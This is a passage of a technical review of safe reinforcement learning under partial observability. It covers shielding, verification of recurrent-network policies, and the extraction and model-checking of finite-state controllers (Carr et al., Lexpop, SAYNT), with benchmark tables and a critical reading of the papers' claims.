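The agents trained behind sub-shields committed no violations during or after learning. They succeeded in 75 percent of runs during training, compared with 90 percent for agents behind a single shield. After training, both groups succeeded in 95 percent.

On small problems, agents with sub-shields needed slightly more data to converge. Carr and colleagues attribute this to sub-shields enforcing safety without pushing the agent toward the goal as effectively. The lower success rate is consistent with the lack of a reach theorem, but it could also come from an intersection that is stricter than necessary. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper doesn't report how often the intersection was empty.

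On problems too large for a single shield, agents with sub-shields clearly did better than unshielded ones. Starting training episodes inside the submodels, as well as at the true starting point, reduced convergence time from about 3,500 episodes to about 2,000. The agent could then practice near the goal without first finding its way there.

Carr and colleagues suggest choosing submodels automatically by looking for parts of the transition graph with few connections between them. This would reduce border crossings, but it ignores observations. The five-cell row went wrong because two cells that look the same lay in different regions. The method would therefore also have to keep states that look the same together where possible. This is difficult in Obstacle, where all the ordinary cells look the same.

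### Reducing the work without splitting the model

Another way to avoid working through every belief support is to restrict the belief-support MDP to a smaller part. Zhou and colleagues search that part for collections of supports in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying its specification. They call such a collection sufficient if an agent in any other winning support can reach it with probability one. The planner then needs to store only that collection and can look for a route to it while acting.

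Scarbro and Mangal replace the winning region over supports with a shield for an agent that can see its state, which is much easier to compute. At run time, they allow an action if, given the agent's belief about the state, this shield would permit it with at least a chosen probability. Their observation probabilities come from limited data, so they track a set of possible beliefs by solving linear programs at each step.

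This moves computation from preparation to run time. The method was practical on models with 16 and 50 states, but not on those with 82 and 344. A version that tracks 500 sampled beliefs needs less computation and ran on all four models, but it does not give the same guarantee.

The support-based shield was also infeasible for Scarbro and Mangal's 344-state version of Refuel, because the number of reachable supports became too large. The comparison is somewhat unfair to support-based shields in general, because Scarbro and Mangal enumerated the supports explicitly. The solver of Junges and colleagues needed only 3 seconds for a 302-state version, although that version is easier because the agent can observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

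All these methods need a model of everything that moves. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) adapts shielded POMCP to environments with several moving agents whose behavior is unknown. It uses past prediction errors to estimate regions where the agents are likely to go next, and computes the shield from these regions. The shield doesn't need the agents' exact transitions, but its protection depends on how often the agents stay within the predicted regions.

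## Turning a recurrent network into a controller that can be checked

A shield restricts what the network can do without examining the network. The alternative is to train first and verify afterward, which requires something that a verification tool can handle. Several groups have tried to verify recurrent networks directly but have succeeded only with small ones. Another approach is to build a finite-state controller that imitates the network, and then verify the controller.

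### Why networks are seldom verified directly

Most tools for verifying trained policies check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. A verification tool considers every sensor reading within a range of noise and tries to prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any of them. This problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A proof about one decision also doesn't show where a long series of decisions will lead.

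Each decision a recurrent network makes depends on the agent's past observations as well as its current one. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, handle this by unrolling the network. For a run of eight steps, they replace the recurrent network with an equivalent memoryless network that has one copy of the recurrent layer for each step. They then describe this network and its environment as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and use a solver to check whether any run violates the property.

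The translation requires rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,x)$. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $x$, so one yes-or-no variable and a few linear constraints describe it exactly. But 16 units over eight steps give 128 of these variables and $2^{128}$ possible combinations. The solver can usually rule out most of these combinations early.

Akintunde and colleagues took a 16-unit network that had learned to balance a pendulum and tested it over at most eight steps. In one three-step run, the solver found that the network kept applying the same force and the pendulum continued to fall. The method allows partial observability, and its answers are exact for its linear approximation of the environment.

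It doesn't extend to much larger networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) compared three methods on a simulated moon lander controlled by two recurrent layers of 32 units. The first is the unrolling method. The second, from *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio), encodes the recurrent network directly. The third, introduced in the 2025 paper, first computes rough bounds on each unit's input. If the bounds show that the input is always positive or always negative, the solver doesn't have to consider both cases. The table gives the seconds each method needed to decide whether the lander's tilt stays below 9 degrees after a given number of steps.

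| Steps | Unrolling | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 7 | <1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27 | 14 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 100 | 72 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241 | 553 |

Ten steps are still a small part of a landing. Checking properties without a time limit is undecidable in general, but Hosseini and colleagues could sometimes prove them by finding an invariant, a set of situations that contains every possible start and that the system never leaves. They proved this way, in 5 to 12 seconds, that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. With a single layer of 32 units, two of four such checks ran out of time.

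These methods also require every possible run to satisfy the property, so they can't establish that an agent reaches its goal with probability 0.9. POMDP problems usually call for this kind of probabilistic guarantee.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates what share of a network's possible memory values would make it choose a forbidden action, given a fixed observation such as an obstacle ahead. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which is believed to be even harder than NP-hard. Many values of the hidden vector, which holds the network's memory, can't result from any actual history, so a tool that considers all of them raises false alarms. The method therefore trains a classifier to recognize the vectors that can occur, then samples from these to estimate the share to within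 a chosen error at a chosen level of confidence. The estimate is statistical, applies to one observation at a time, and doesn't prove anything about whole runs.

### Verifying a network to find where it needs a shield

Direct verification can also reduce how often a shield has to run. A shield that checks every action slows the agent down, and most of the checks are unnecessary if the network is usually right. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) divide the space of possible inputs into small regions in advance and estimate by sampling which ones are safe. A verifier then tries to prove that the network makes no unsafe decision in those regions, and the shield runs only in regions not proved safe.

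More than 250 agents were trained with PPO to cross a small arena, using networks with two layers of 16 ReLUs. The five best had no collisions in 100 trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In further runs without a shield, the five collided in 0.21 to 0.62 percent of trials. An agent that collides in 0.3 percent of trials has about a three in four chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

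With a shield that checked every action, the agents took 31 to 40 times as long to run. When the shield ran only in the unproved regions, it was active 29 to 45 percent of the time, and the agents took 13 to 22 times as long. The slowdown was this large partly because the shield had to check 1,000 formulas. In a second task with a simulated robot, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

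The paper describes its input domains as fully observable, but the tasks are partially observable in the POMDP sense. The agent sees its own position, the target and the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, but not the map, which varies between episodes. Partial observability causes little trouble in the first task because the safety rule depends only on the current reading. The agent must not move farther in any direction than the measured distance. A network without memory can satisfy this rule, and a verifier can check compliance one decision at a time.

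No such rule exists for the corridor from the earlier sections, because "right" is safe in cell 1 and fatal in cell 4, and the two cells look the same. Corsi and colleagues face a mild form of this problem in their second task, where an obstacle can lie between two beams of the robot's distance sensor. They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the stated rules, not every possible collision.

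### From a hidden vector to memory nodes

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine a recurrent network with exact verification by not verifying the network at all. They extended the method in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). It repeats the following steps:

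1. A model checker computes a good policy for the fully observable version of the model. The program samples runs of this policy and records the observations and actions.
2. A recurrent network learns from these records to predict the next action from the history.
3. The program extracts a finite-state controller from the network.
4. A model checker analyzes the Markov chain that the controller induces in the POMDP.
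5. If the specification fails, the program finds out where, and then either gives the controller more memory or trains the network on new data.

The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a gated design like the GRU. Its gates use smooth functions rather than ReLUs, so the exact encoding of Akintunde and colleagues would not apply to it. The extraction method doesn't have this restriction because it only runs the network and doesn't analyze its equations.

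To extract the controller, Carr and colleagues adapt quantized bottleneck insertion, a technique that Koul, Fern and Greydanus published in 2019. A small additional network compresses the LSTM's hidden vector into $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. The result can take at most $3^B$ values, for instance 9 when $B=2$. Each value that occurs becomes a memory node.

To connect the nodes, the program runs the modified network in the POMDP and builds the controller's table of memory updates by recording the node, action, next observation and next node at each step. It reads the action probabilities for each node and observation from the network's output layer. If the same node, action and observation led to different next nodes in different runs, the table would need random updates, but Carr and colleagues use fixed updates because they judge that random ones don't justify the extra sampling.

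The bound of $3^B$ depends on the width of the bottleneck, which the user chooses separately from the size of the hidden vector. The controllers in the 2020 experiments had between 2 and 16 nodes. Marzari and Marchesini object that this kind of extraction scales exponentially with the size of the hidden vector. Their objection could still matter for harder tasks, because a more complex network may need a wider bottleneck before the controller imitates it well.

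The two papers leave the amount of memory unclear because they use the same symbol for the bottleneck's width and the maximum number of nodes. The 2021 experiments set it to 8, which would allow 6,561 nodes if the symbol means the width and 8 if it means the maximum.

### More memory or more data?

The model checker computes the probability of success, or the expected cost, from every pair of a memory node and a state. If the controller fails the specification, the program collects the critical pairs, which are those where the probability is too low or the expected cost is too high. A controller can fail because it has too few nodes to imitate the network or because the network has learned too little.

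To decide between these explanations, the program measures how random the controller's choices are at the critical pairs. For a distribution $\mu$ over the actions in $A$, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(\mu) = -\sum_{a\in A}\mu(a)\,\log_{|A|}\mu(a).$$

The normalized entropy is 0 if the controller always chooses the same action and 1 if it chooses all actions equally often. If the average over the critical pairs is above a threshold such as 0.5, the program treats the choices as arbitrary and trains the network on more data. If the average is lower, the network's choices seem consistent, so the program allows the controller more memory. An outline in the 2020 paper reverses this rule, but that paper's introduction and later sections agree with the 2021 version.

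Carr and colleagues illustrate the loop with a five-state model. Three of the states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, give the same observation, "blue", and the agent starts in each with probability 1/3. It can go up or down, and the specification requires it to reach $s_3$ with probability at least 0.9.

Suppose the first controller has one node and always goes up. It reaches $s_3$ with probability 1/3, and the model checker reports $s_0$ and $s_1$ as critical. The entropy at both is 0 because the controller never varies its choice, so the program adds memory. With two nodes, the controller can go up first and then down if the observation is still blue, which meets the bound of 0.9.

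The same example shows a weakness in the rule. The paper lists three possible training sequences, "up, then down", "down", and "up", each ending in $s_3$. A network trained on them goes up first with probability 2/3 and down first with probability 1/3. The entropy of this choice is 0.92, so the rule requires more data. But the uncertainty arises because the policy that produced the sequences could see the state and chose different actions in states that look the same to the network, so more sequences from that policy would leave the proportions unchanged.

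The 2021 paper's retraining step partly addresses this. The new runs start from the critical states, and the program first changes the policy that generates them. For each observation $z$, it looks for action probabilities that give the best result in the worst state with that observation:

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid z)}\;\min_{s:\,O(s)=z}\;\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid z)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,p^*(s')$$

Here $p^*(s')$ is the previously computed probability of success from $s'$. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

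In the corridor, suppose the values $p^*$ come from a controller that always goes up. It succeeds from cells 2, 3 and 4 but never leaves cell 1. Going right would help in cell 1, so the result there equals the probability of "right". In cell 4 it would be fatal, so the result there equals the probability of "up". The best compromise is to choose each direction half the time. This policy is poor, but its runs include moves right, so the network can learn what follows them, which it could not do from runs of the old controller. Carr and colleagues likewise expect the step to improve the training data but not to solve the problem by itself.

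In the tests, the choices became less random as the network received more data. With little data, controllers with more nodes often behaved more randomly than those with fewer, which supports the idea of fixing the network before adding memory. Adding memory then helped, up to about six to eight nodes. The number of critical states fell as the network was retrained, and the policies rarely improved much after the eighth round.

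The loop is sound, because the model checker verifies each controller exactly, but it can't be complete, because the underlying problem is undecidable.

### Results on mazes, grids and rocks

Instead of stopping when a specification was satisfied, Carr and colleagues always ran ten rounds and tried to get the best value they could. Their test problems include four families:

- **Maze:** the agent sees only the walls next to it and must reach a goal in as few steps as possible.
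- **Grid:** the agent starts at a random place in a square and must find one corner. It observes nothing until it arrives.
- **Navigation:** the agent must reach a target without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. It sees only its surroundings.
- **RockSample:** a rover earns rewards for drilling good rocks and can use a noisy sensor to check which rocks are good.

The table compares the extracted controllers with an earlier version of the method that used hand-designed memory, and with the better of two conventional POMDP solvers. The number after Grid and Navigation is the width of the grid. RockSample and Navigation 30 appear only in the 2021 paper, and the other figures come from the 2020 paper.

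| Problem | States | Measure | Extracted | Handcrafted memory | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 11 | cost | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Maze 5 | 23 | cost | 13.29 | 14.40 | 12.04 |
| Maze 10 | 38 | cost | 23.02 | 100.21 | out of memory |
| Grid 4 | 16 | cost | 4.20 | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Grid 5 | 25 | cost | 5.91 | 6.62 | 5.42 |
| Grid 10 | 100 | cost | 12.92 | 13.63 | out of memory |
| Grid 25 | 625 | cost | 35.32 | 531.05 | out of memory |
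| Navigation 4 | 256 | probability | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Navigation 10 | 10,000 | probability | 0.90 | 0.85 | out of memory |
| Navigation 20 | 160,000 | probability | 0.98 | 0.96 | out of memory |
| Navigation 30 | 810,000 | probability | 0.97 | 0.95 | out of memory |
| RockSample 5, 5 | 801 | reward | 15.00 | 18.40 | 19.23 |
| RockSample 7, 8 | 12,545 | reward | 19.53 | 20.32 | 21.46 |

The method's main strength is the size of the models it can handle. Navigation 20 took about 2.3 hours and Navigation 30 about 17. Navigation 40 exceeded the limit of 28 hours, mostly because of the time needed to build and check the induced Markov chain. Verification took little time on smaller models. In Navigation 5, it took 2 of the 312 seconds, while training the network took 206.

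For the two largest problems, the network learned from runs on a grid only 10 cells wide. This works because the agent sees only its surroundings, which look much the same on a larger grid. The verified values still hold for the full grid because the model checker analyzed the controller there.

The papers claim to handle models three orders of magnitude larger than comparable tools can. This is fair for Navigation, where the only solver that could handle the specification ran out of memory at 625 states, but less so for the benchmarks as a whole. The other solver returned a result for a RockSample model with 12,545 states, and the largest Navigation model is only about 65 times that size.

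One result differs between the papers for no stated reason. The 2020 paper gives a probability of 0.90 for the extracted controller in Navigation 10, while the 2021 paper gives 0.85. Both report the same running time to a hundredth of a second.

### How close are the controllers to the optimum?

Both papers state that the extracted policies are within 2 percent of the optimum. This is true of Maze 1, Grid 4 and Navigation 4, but the controller for Maze 5 has a cost 10 percent higher than the solver's policy, and the one for Grid 5 has a cost 9 percent higher. The 2021 paper adds problems with larger gaps. In a delivery task on a slippery grid 4 cells wide, the basic method reached a probability of 0.80, while the solver reached 0.90. Training on a larger model that also tracks progress through the task raised the basic method's result to 0.85.

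The claim can't be checked in the same way for the larger models, where the solvers ran out of memory, but for Grid a simple policy provides a comparison. Suppose every move succeeds and the agent starts anywhere except the goal, which is in the top right corner. An agent that alternates between moving up and right needs only two memory nodes. If it starts $v$ rows below the goal and $h$ columns to its left, it arrives after $\max(2v-1,\,2h)$ moves. The average over all starting cells is 4.13 moves for Grid 4 and 5.42 for Grid 5, exactly matching the solver's values.

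For the larger grids, the same policy takes 11.97 moves on Grid 10 and 31.89 on Grid 25. The extracted controllers take 8 and 11 percent more moves than this, and the one for Grid 25 used 16 memory nodes. The optimal policy is at least as good as the alternating policy, so these controllers are also well outside the 2 percent. The Grid 25 controller is 15 times better than the handcrafted-memory baseline of 531.05 moves mainly because that baseline is so poor.

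On RockSample, the extracted controllers did worse than both alternatives. For the version with 801 states, the reward was 22 percent below the solver's.

None of this affects the guarantees. If the model checker computes a success probability of 0.85 for a controller, the controller succeeds with that probability in the model, and a user who needs only 0.8 can accept the controller without knowing the optimal probability.

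### The proof covers the controller, not the network

The model checker examines only the controller, never the recurrent network, although the titles of both papers describe the recurrent policies as verifiable. Carr and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that the guarantees "do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy". The controller only imitates the network, and rounding the hidden vector discards information that the network may use later.

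For example, suppose one number in a network's memory starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 percent at every step, and the network switches to a dangerous action when the number falls below 0.5, which happens after 69 steps. If the runs used to build the controller last only 50 steps, the number rounds to 1 throughout them, so the controller represents it with a single node that never changes. The model checker can then correctly prove that the controller is safe forever, even though the network it was built from is not.

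The papers report how accurately the network predicts its training data (84 to 90 percent in Navigation), but they don't measure how often the controller and the network choose the same action.

The gap disappears if the agent runs the controller instead of the network. The network is then used only to find a controller, so its flaws matter only if they lead to a poor one, which the model checker would detect. The controller also needs no neural network hardware, since it is a table with a few nodes. But the agent loses any of the network's skill that the controller does not reproduce.

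### Learning from a policy that sees the state

The second limit concerns the training data. The policies that generate it come from the fully observable model, so the network learns to copy an expert who knows more than it does. Carr and colleagues describe this as a heuristic known as QMDP, which rates an action $a$ in belief $b$ by

$$Q_a(b)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ is the action's value for an agent that can see the state. These values are quick to compute even for millions of states, but they assume that all uncertainty disappears after the next action.

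In the corridor, copying such an expert works if the agent always starts in cell 1. The expert goes right once and then up, and a network with memory can learn to do the same. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the four cells, the expert goes right from cell 1 and up from the others. A network that copies these frequencies goes right first in a quarter of all episodes, whichever cell it is in. This takes it into the trap from cell 4 in 6.25 percent of episodes and, through a two-cell slip, from cell 3 in another 0.6 percent, whereas going up first would have been completely safe.

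An expert that sees the full state also never gathers information. In RockSample, it already knows which rocks are good, so checking a rock never appears in the training data. Carr and colleagues had to make the agent check the nearest rock from time to time. They call this fix far from optimal, and it helps to explain the low rewards. The handcrafted controllers earned higher rewards, so memory was not the main problem there.

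The network therefore learns by supervised imitation rather than deep reinforcement learning, which could have taught it that checking a rock is worthwhile. The 2021 paper leaves deep reinforcement learning to future work, but suggests adapting the loop by starting some of the learner's episodes in the critical states that the model checker has found. Hudák and colleagues later extracted controllers from networks trained by deep reinforcement learning.

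## Extracting verified controllers from deep reinforcement learning at scale

Carr and colleagues trained their networks to imitate an expert that sees the full state, so the networks could not learn when gathering information is worthwhile. Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, uses deep reinforcement learning instead, then extracts a controller and verifies it with Storm. The largest single model in their tests has 520,000 states, and training and extraction together take about half an hour.

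### Training in a simulator built from the model

Lexpop needs a complete POMDP with exact transition probabilities, which it uses to simulate the environment for training and to verify the finished controller. The learner receives only observations and rewards, and training never computes a belief or solves the fully observable version of the problem. The method scales mainly for this reason, since a simulator looks up only one transition at a time, while a solver that searches through beliefs or controllers has far more to examine as the model grows.

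Storm can simulate a model, but running many copies at once took too many resources, so Hudák and colleagues wrote their own simulator. Storm reads the model file and converts it into compact tables of transitions, which the simulator uses to run 256 copies in parallel. PPO trains an LSTM whose hidden vector has 32 numbers. Training lasts 4,000 rounds and takes about 23 minutes on a laptop processor. If each round collects 32 steps from every copy, as the published settings suggest, the agent takes about 33 million steps.

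The learner's objective differs from the specification in two ways. In problems about reaching a target, the learner receives a reward of 40 on arrival and no penalty for failing, because penalties usually made the policies too cautious. It also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, although the specifications have no discounting. A reward 138 steps away therefore counts for half as much as an immediate one. A factor of 0.99 changed which policy was best, and 0.999 made learning unstable. These differences can lead to a worse policy but not to a wrong guarantee, since Storm evaluates the controller on the original specification.

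Many of the test models allow only some actions in each state. Masking the illegal actions, so that the agent could choose only legal ones, sometimes made learning collapse. Hudák and colleagues attribute this to sampling actions from a different distribution than the one the agent produced, a mismatch that Huang and Ontañón had found slows learning. The best option Hudák and colleagues found was to let the agent choose any action and have the simulator replace an illegal choice with a random legal one without informing the agent. They used masking only when they sampled runs for the extraction.

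### Merging histories with Alergia

Lexpop offers two ways to extract a controller. Both use the same data, and neither uses the network's internals. The data consist of a little over a million steps of the trained policy, each recorded as an observation and the action that followed.

The first is Alergia, an algorithm that learns a probabilistic automaton from recorded sequences. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) adapted it to systems with inputs and outputs and used it to learn models of unknown systems, such as slot machines. Lexpop applies Alergia to the policy, so the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions.

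Alergia first builds a prefix tree, in which every distinct history in the data is a node. Two runs share a path through the tree until their histories differ. Each branch records the number of runs that took it.

For example, suppose "up" works only half the time in the corridor, and the trained policy goes right once and then up until it gets out. A sample of 1,000 runs would give roughly this tree:

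| Node | Actions so far | Runs still in the corridor | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_0$ | none | 1,000 | right |
| $n_1$ | right | 1,000 | up |
| $n_2$ | right, up | 500 | up |
| $n_3$ | right, up, up | 250 | up |
| … | … | … | up |

The algorithm then merges nodes whose futures look alike. It keeps a set of final nodes, which at first contains only the root, and compares each of their successors with them. In the corridor, the steps are:

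1. It compares $n_1$ with $n_0$. The policy goes up after one history and right after the other, so $n_1$ becomes a second final node.
2. It compares $n_2$ with both. The policy behaves as it does in $n_1$, so the two nodes merge.
3. The merged node now has a branch "up" that leads back to itself. Since $n_3$ followed $n_2$ on the same branch, it has to join the merged node too, and so does the rest of the chain.
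4. The algorithm divides the counts on each node's branches by their total, which gives the controller's action probabilities.

The result is the two-node controller from the start of this report, although the tree could have been arbitrarily long. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) calls step 3 an implied merge. This merge follows from the assumption that a node, an observation and an action together determine the next node. AALpy is the software library Lexpop uses for this method.

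Real policies choose at random, so the algorithm needs a statistical test to decide whether two nodes behave alike. Suppose the policy chose some action $f_1$ times out of $n_1$ in one node and $f_2$ times out of $n_2$ in another, after the same observation. The usual test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, accepts a merge if

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

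for every observation and action, and if all matching pairs of successors pass the same test. The user chooses $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 100 visits to each node, the test accepts any difference below 0.27, so it would merge a node where the policy goes up half the time with one where it goes up three quarters of the time.

Hudák and colleagues use a chi-squared test, which clearly separates these two nodes. The stricter test preserves more of the policy's behavior but gives slightly larger controllers, which take longer to verify.

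If the policy is a finite-state controller, Alergia recovers it in the limit of unlimited data. But a recurrent policy may not be one, and the data are limited. Mao and colleagues treat two nodes as compatible unless there is evidence against it, so histories that occur only a few times tend to merge whether or not they belong together. The problem grows with the number of possible observations, because the same data are then spread over more branches. The user also cannot set the controller's size in advance.

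### A network with a chosen number of memory nodes

The second method trains another neural network to imitate the policy. Hudák and colleagues call this network a self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network, or SIG. Its memory is always in one of $|N|$ nodes, and the user sets $|N|$ in advance. At each step, the network receives an observation and its current memory node. It outputs action probabilities and a score for each possible next node, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

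The difficulty is training through a random choice of node. Choosing a node is a jump from one value to another, so a small change in the scores usually changes nothing and gives no gradient to learn from. The method in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces the jump with a smooth approximation. It adds random noise $g_i$ to each score $p_i$ and computes

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p+g}{\tau}\right).$$

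The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so node $i$ has the largest $p_i+g_i$ with exactly its softmax probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $y$ is to a definite choice.

Suppose three nodes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.4. At $\tau=1$, the memory vector is (0.53, 0.37, 0.10), a blend of all three nodes. At $\tau=0.1$, it is (0.97, 0.03, 0.00), which nearly selects the first node. Lexpop lowers the temperature during training, so the network starts learning with smooth memory and ends up with memory close to that of a finite-state controller.

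The training adjusts the network until its action probabilities match the recorded actions of the recurrent policy as well as possible. The program then builds the controller by querying the network once for every memory node $n$ and observation $z$:

1. It encodes $n$ as a vector with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere.
2. It feeds this vector and $z$ into the network, which returns action probabilities and a hidden vector.
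3. It passes the hidden vector through the last layer to get the probabilities of the next node.
4. It enters both sets of probabilities in the controller's table.

Finally, the program deletes any nodes that the controller cannot reach. It queries the network for every combination of node and observation, which takes 2,667 queries for three nodes and the 889 observations of the largest model, drone-2-8-1. The table therefore has no gaps for situations that were missing from the sampled runs, though the network's outputs for those situations may still be poor.

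This design fixes three faults of the quantized bottlenecks that Carr and colleagues used:

- The number of possible nodes grows exponentially with the width of a quantized bottleneck, whereas the new network has one output per node, so the user can ask for any number.
- A quantized bottleneck always moves to the same next node in the same situation, while the new network can choose the next node at random.
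- Rounding has no useful gradient, so earlier methods trained as if the rounding had not happened, which biases the updates. The Gumbel-softmax function has a true gradient, although it is the gradient of the smooth approximation and not of the final controller.

Hudák and colleagues also tried training the new network directly with PPO, which would have made extraction unnecessary. The discrete memory hampered exploration, and learning was much slower. An unrestricted recurrent network is apparently easier to train, even if its final behavior needs little memory.

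### SAYNT, a solver that uses the whole model

The experiments compare Lexpop with SAYNT, which Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Search and Explore*. SAYNT combines two methods that work directly on the model's probabilities.

The first method, belief exploration, is part of Storm. It starts from the initial belief and computes which beliefs can follow, up to some limit. Beyond the limit, it assumes that the agent switches to a simple controller that is already known. If this controller succeeds with probability $p_{s,n}$ from state $s$ and memory node $n$, its value in belief $b$ is

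$$\underline{V}(b)=\max_{n}\sum_{s} b(s)\,p_{s,n}.$$

Storm then finds the best policy for the finite model that results. A better backup controller gives a better policy without any further exploration.

The second method, from a tool called PAYNT, searches through all controllers with a given number of nodes. To avoid testing them one by one, it analyzes a model that may behave like a different controller from the set at every step. No controller in the set can do better than this model, so if the model's best value is too low, PAYNT can discard the whole set. Otherwise, it splits the set and analyzes each part. The number of controllers still grows very quickly. In one example with only nine reachable beliefs, PAYNT had to search about 20 billion candidates to find the best three-node controller.

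SAYNT alternates between belief exploration and a search for controllers. Belief exploration uses the controllers from the search as backups, and the policy from belief exploration determines which actions the search tries first. In a synthetic test of reaching a target in as few steps as possible, belief exploration alone produced a policy that needed 18,870 steps on average, and the search alone produced one that needed 8,223. Together they found the optimum of 4,805.

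### Results after half an hour

Hudák and colleagues gave SAYNT 30 minutes per model. Lexpop needed 23 minutes for training and 2 to 8 minutes for extraction. They ran Lexpop with ten different random seeds and averaged the middle half of the results, but ran SAYNT only once because it is deterministic. Higher values in the table are better. The values for the last three models are probabilities of success, and the negative values are costs. The recurrent policy's values come from simulation, while the controllers' values are exact. All the controllers in the last column have three nodes.

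| Model | States | Observations | SAYNT | Recurrent policy | Alergia (nodes) | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
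| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Lexpop did better than SAYNT on the five largest models. The reported p-value of 0.00098 is what a sign test gives when all ten runs favor the same method, so every controller Lexpop extracted for these models beat SAYNT's, and the differences are not due to lucky seeds. On the largest models, SAYNT relied mainly on a memoryless policy that it found at the start and could not improve.

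On rocks-16, every extracted controller did worse than SAYNT's. Most of the gap came from the recurrent policy, which was already 11 points behind before extraction; the SIG controller lost only half a point more. Hudák and colleagues attribute the result to SAYNT's full knowledge of the model. Belief exploration also suits this kind of problem. On the smaller Rocks-12, Andriushchenko and colleagues used it with an extra technique called clipping and found the optimal cost of 20 in 15 seconds, while PAYNT's search stopped at 42. On the similar RockSample, Carr and colleagues trained a policy to imitate an expert that sees the full state. Lexpop learns from rewards instead and still did poorly on rocks-16, so learning from rewards does not automatically solve such problems.

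The choice of models favors Lexpop. Hudák and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing solvers could not handle, and they made their own larger versions of evade and intercept. They claim that Lexpop scales better than the method of Carr and colleagues, but they could not get that method to run, so no direct comparison supports the claim. The earlier method solved an even larger model, although it took many hours.

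Verifying a controller's value also doesn't guarantee that the value is good. The controller for drone-2-8-1 fails 42 percent of the time, and nobody knows how much better the best policy would be.

### Why three memory nodes can be enough

A three-node controller chooses its action from both its current node and the current observation, so its table can be large even with few nodes. In evade-n17, which has 314,000 states and 158,000 observations, the table has up to 474,000 entries. Observations in some of these models are also very informative. In evade-n17, each one leaves about two possible states on average, so most of the agent's information comes from the observation rather than from memory.

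This doesn't explain drone-2-8-1, where an average observation fits 585 states. A second reason may matter more there, which is that a controller doesn't have to track the belief. It needs different nodes only for histories that call for different actions after the same observation. In the corridor, the belief keeps changing as the agent moves, but two nodes are enough to act perfectly.

*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) converts policies that Storm computed by belief exploration, without neural networks, into small controllers. More than half of the controllers had fewer than four nodes, and over 80 percent had fewer than ten. In one case, a policy with 4,517 beliefs was reduced to a controller with 12 nodes.

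Controllers with less memory sometimes performed better. In one of Bork and colleagues' problems, an exact copy of Storm's policy needed 61 nodes and had an expected cost of 3,009. Storm had stopped exploring at some point and used a poor backup policy from there. When Bork and colleagues let the algorithm replace the backup policy with whatever choices gave the smallest controller, it produced a single-node controller with an expected cost of 98.

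Randomness can also replace memory. Suppose an agent has to go right 50 times and then down, without observing its position. A deterministic controller needs about 50 nodes to count the steps. A controller that moves to its second node with probability 0.02 after each step needs only two nodes, and goes right 50 times on average before it turns. It will often turn too early or too late, which is harmless only if the agent can try again. SIG controllers can do this because their memory updates may be random.

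Hudák and colleagues set a limit of three nodes for all seven models before extraction, and they report no results for one or two nodes. The experiments therefore do not show that three is the right number, and some of these models might need no memory.

### What the extraction loses

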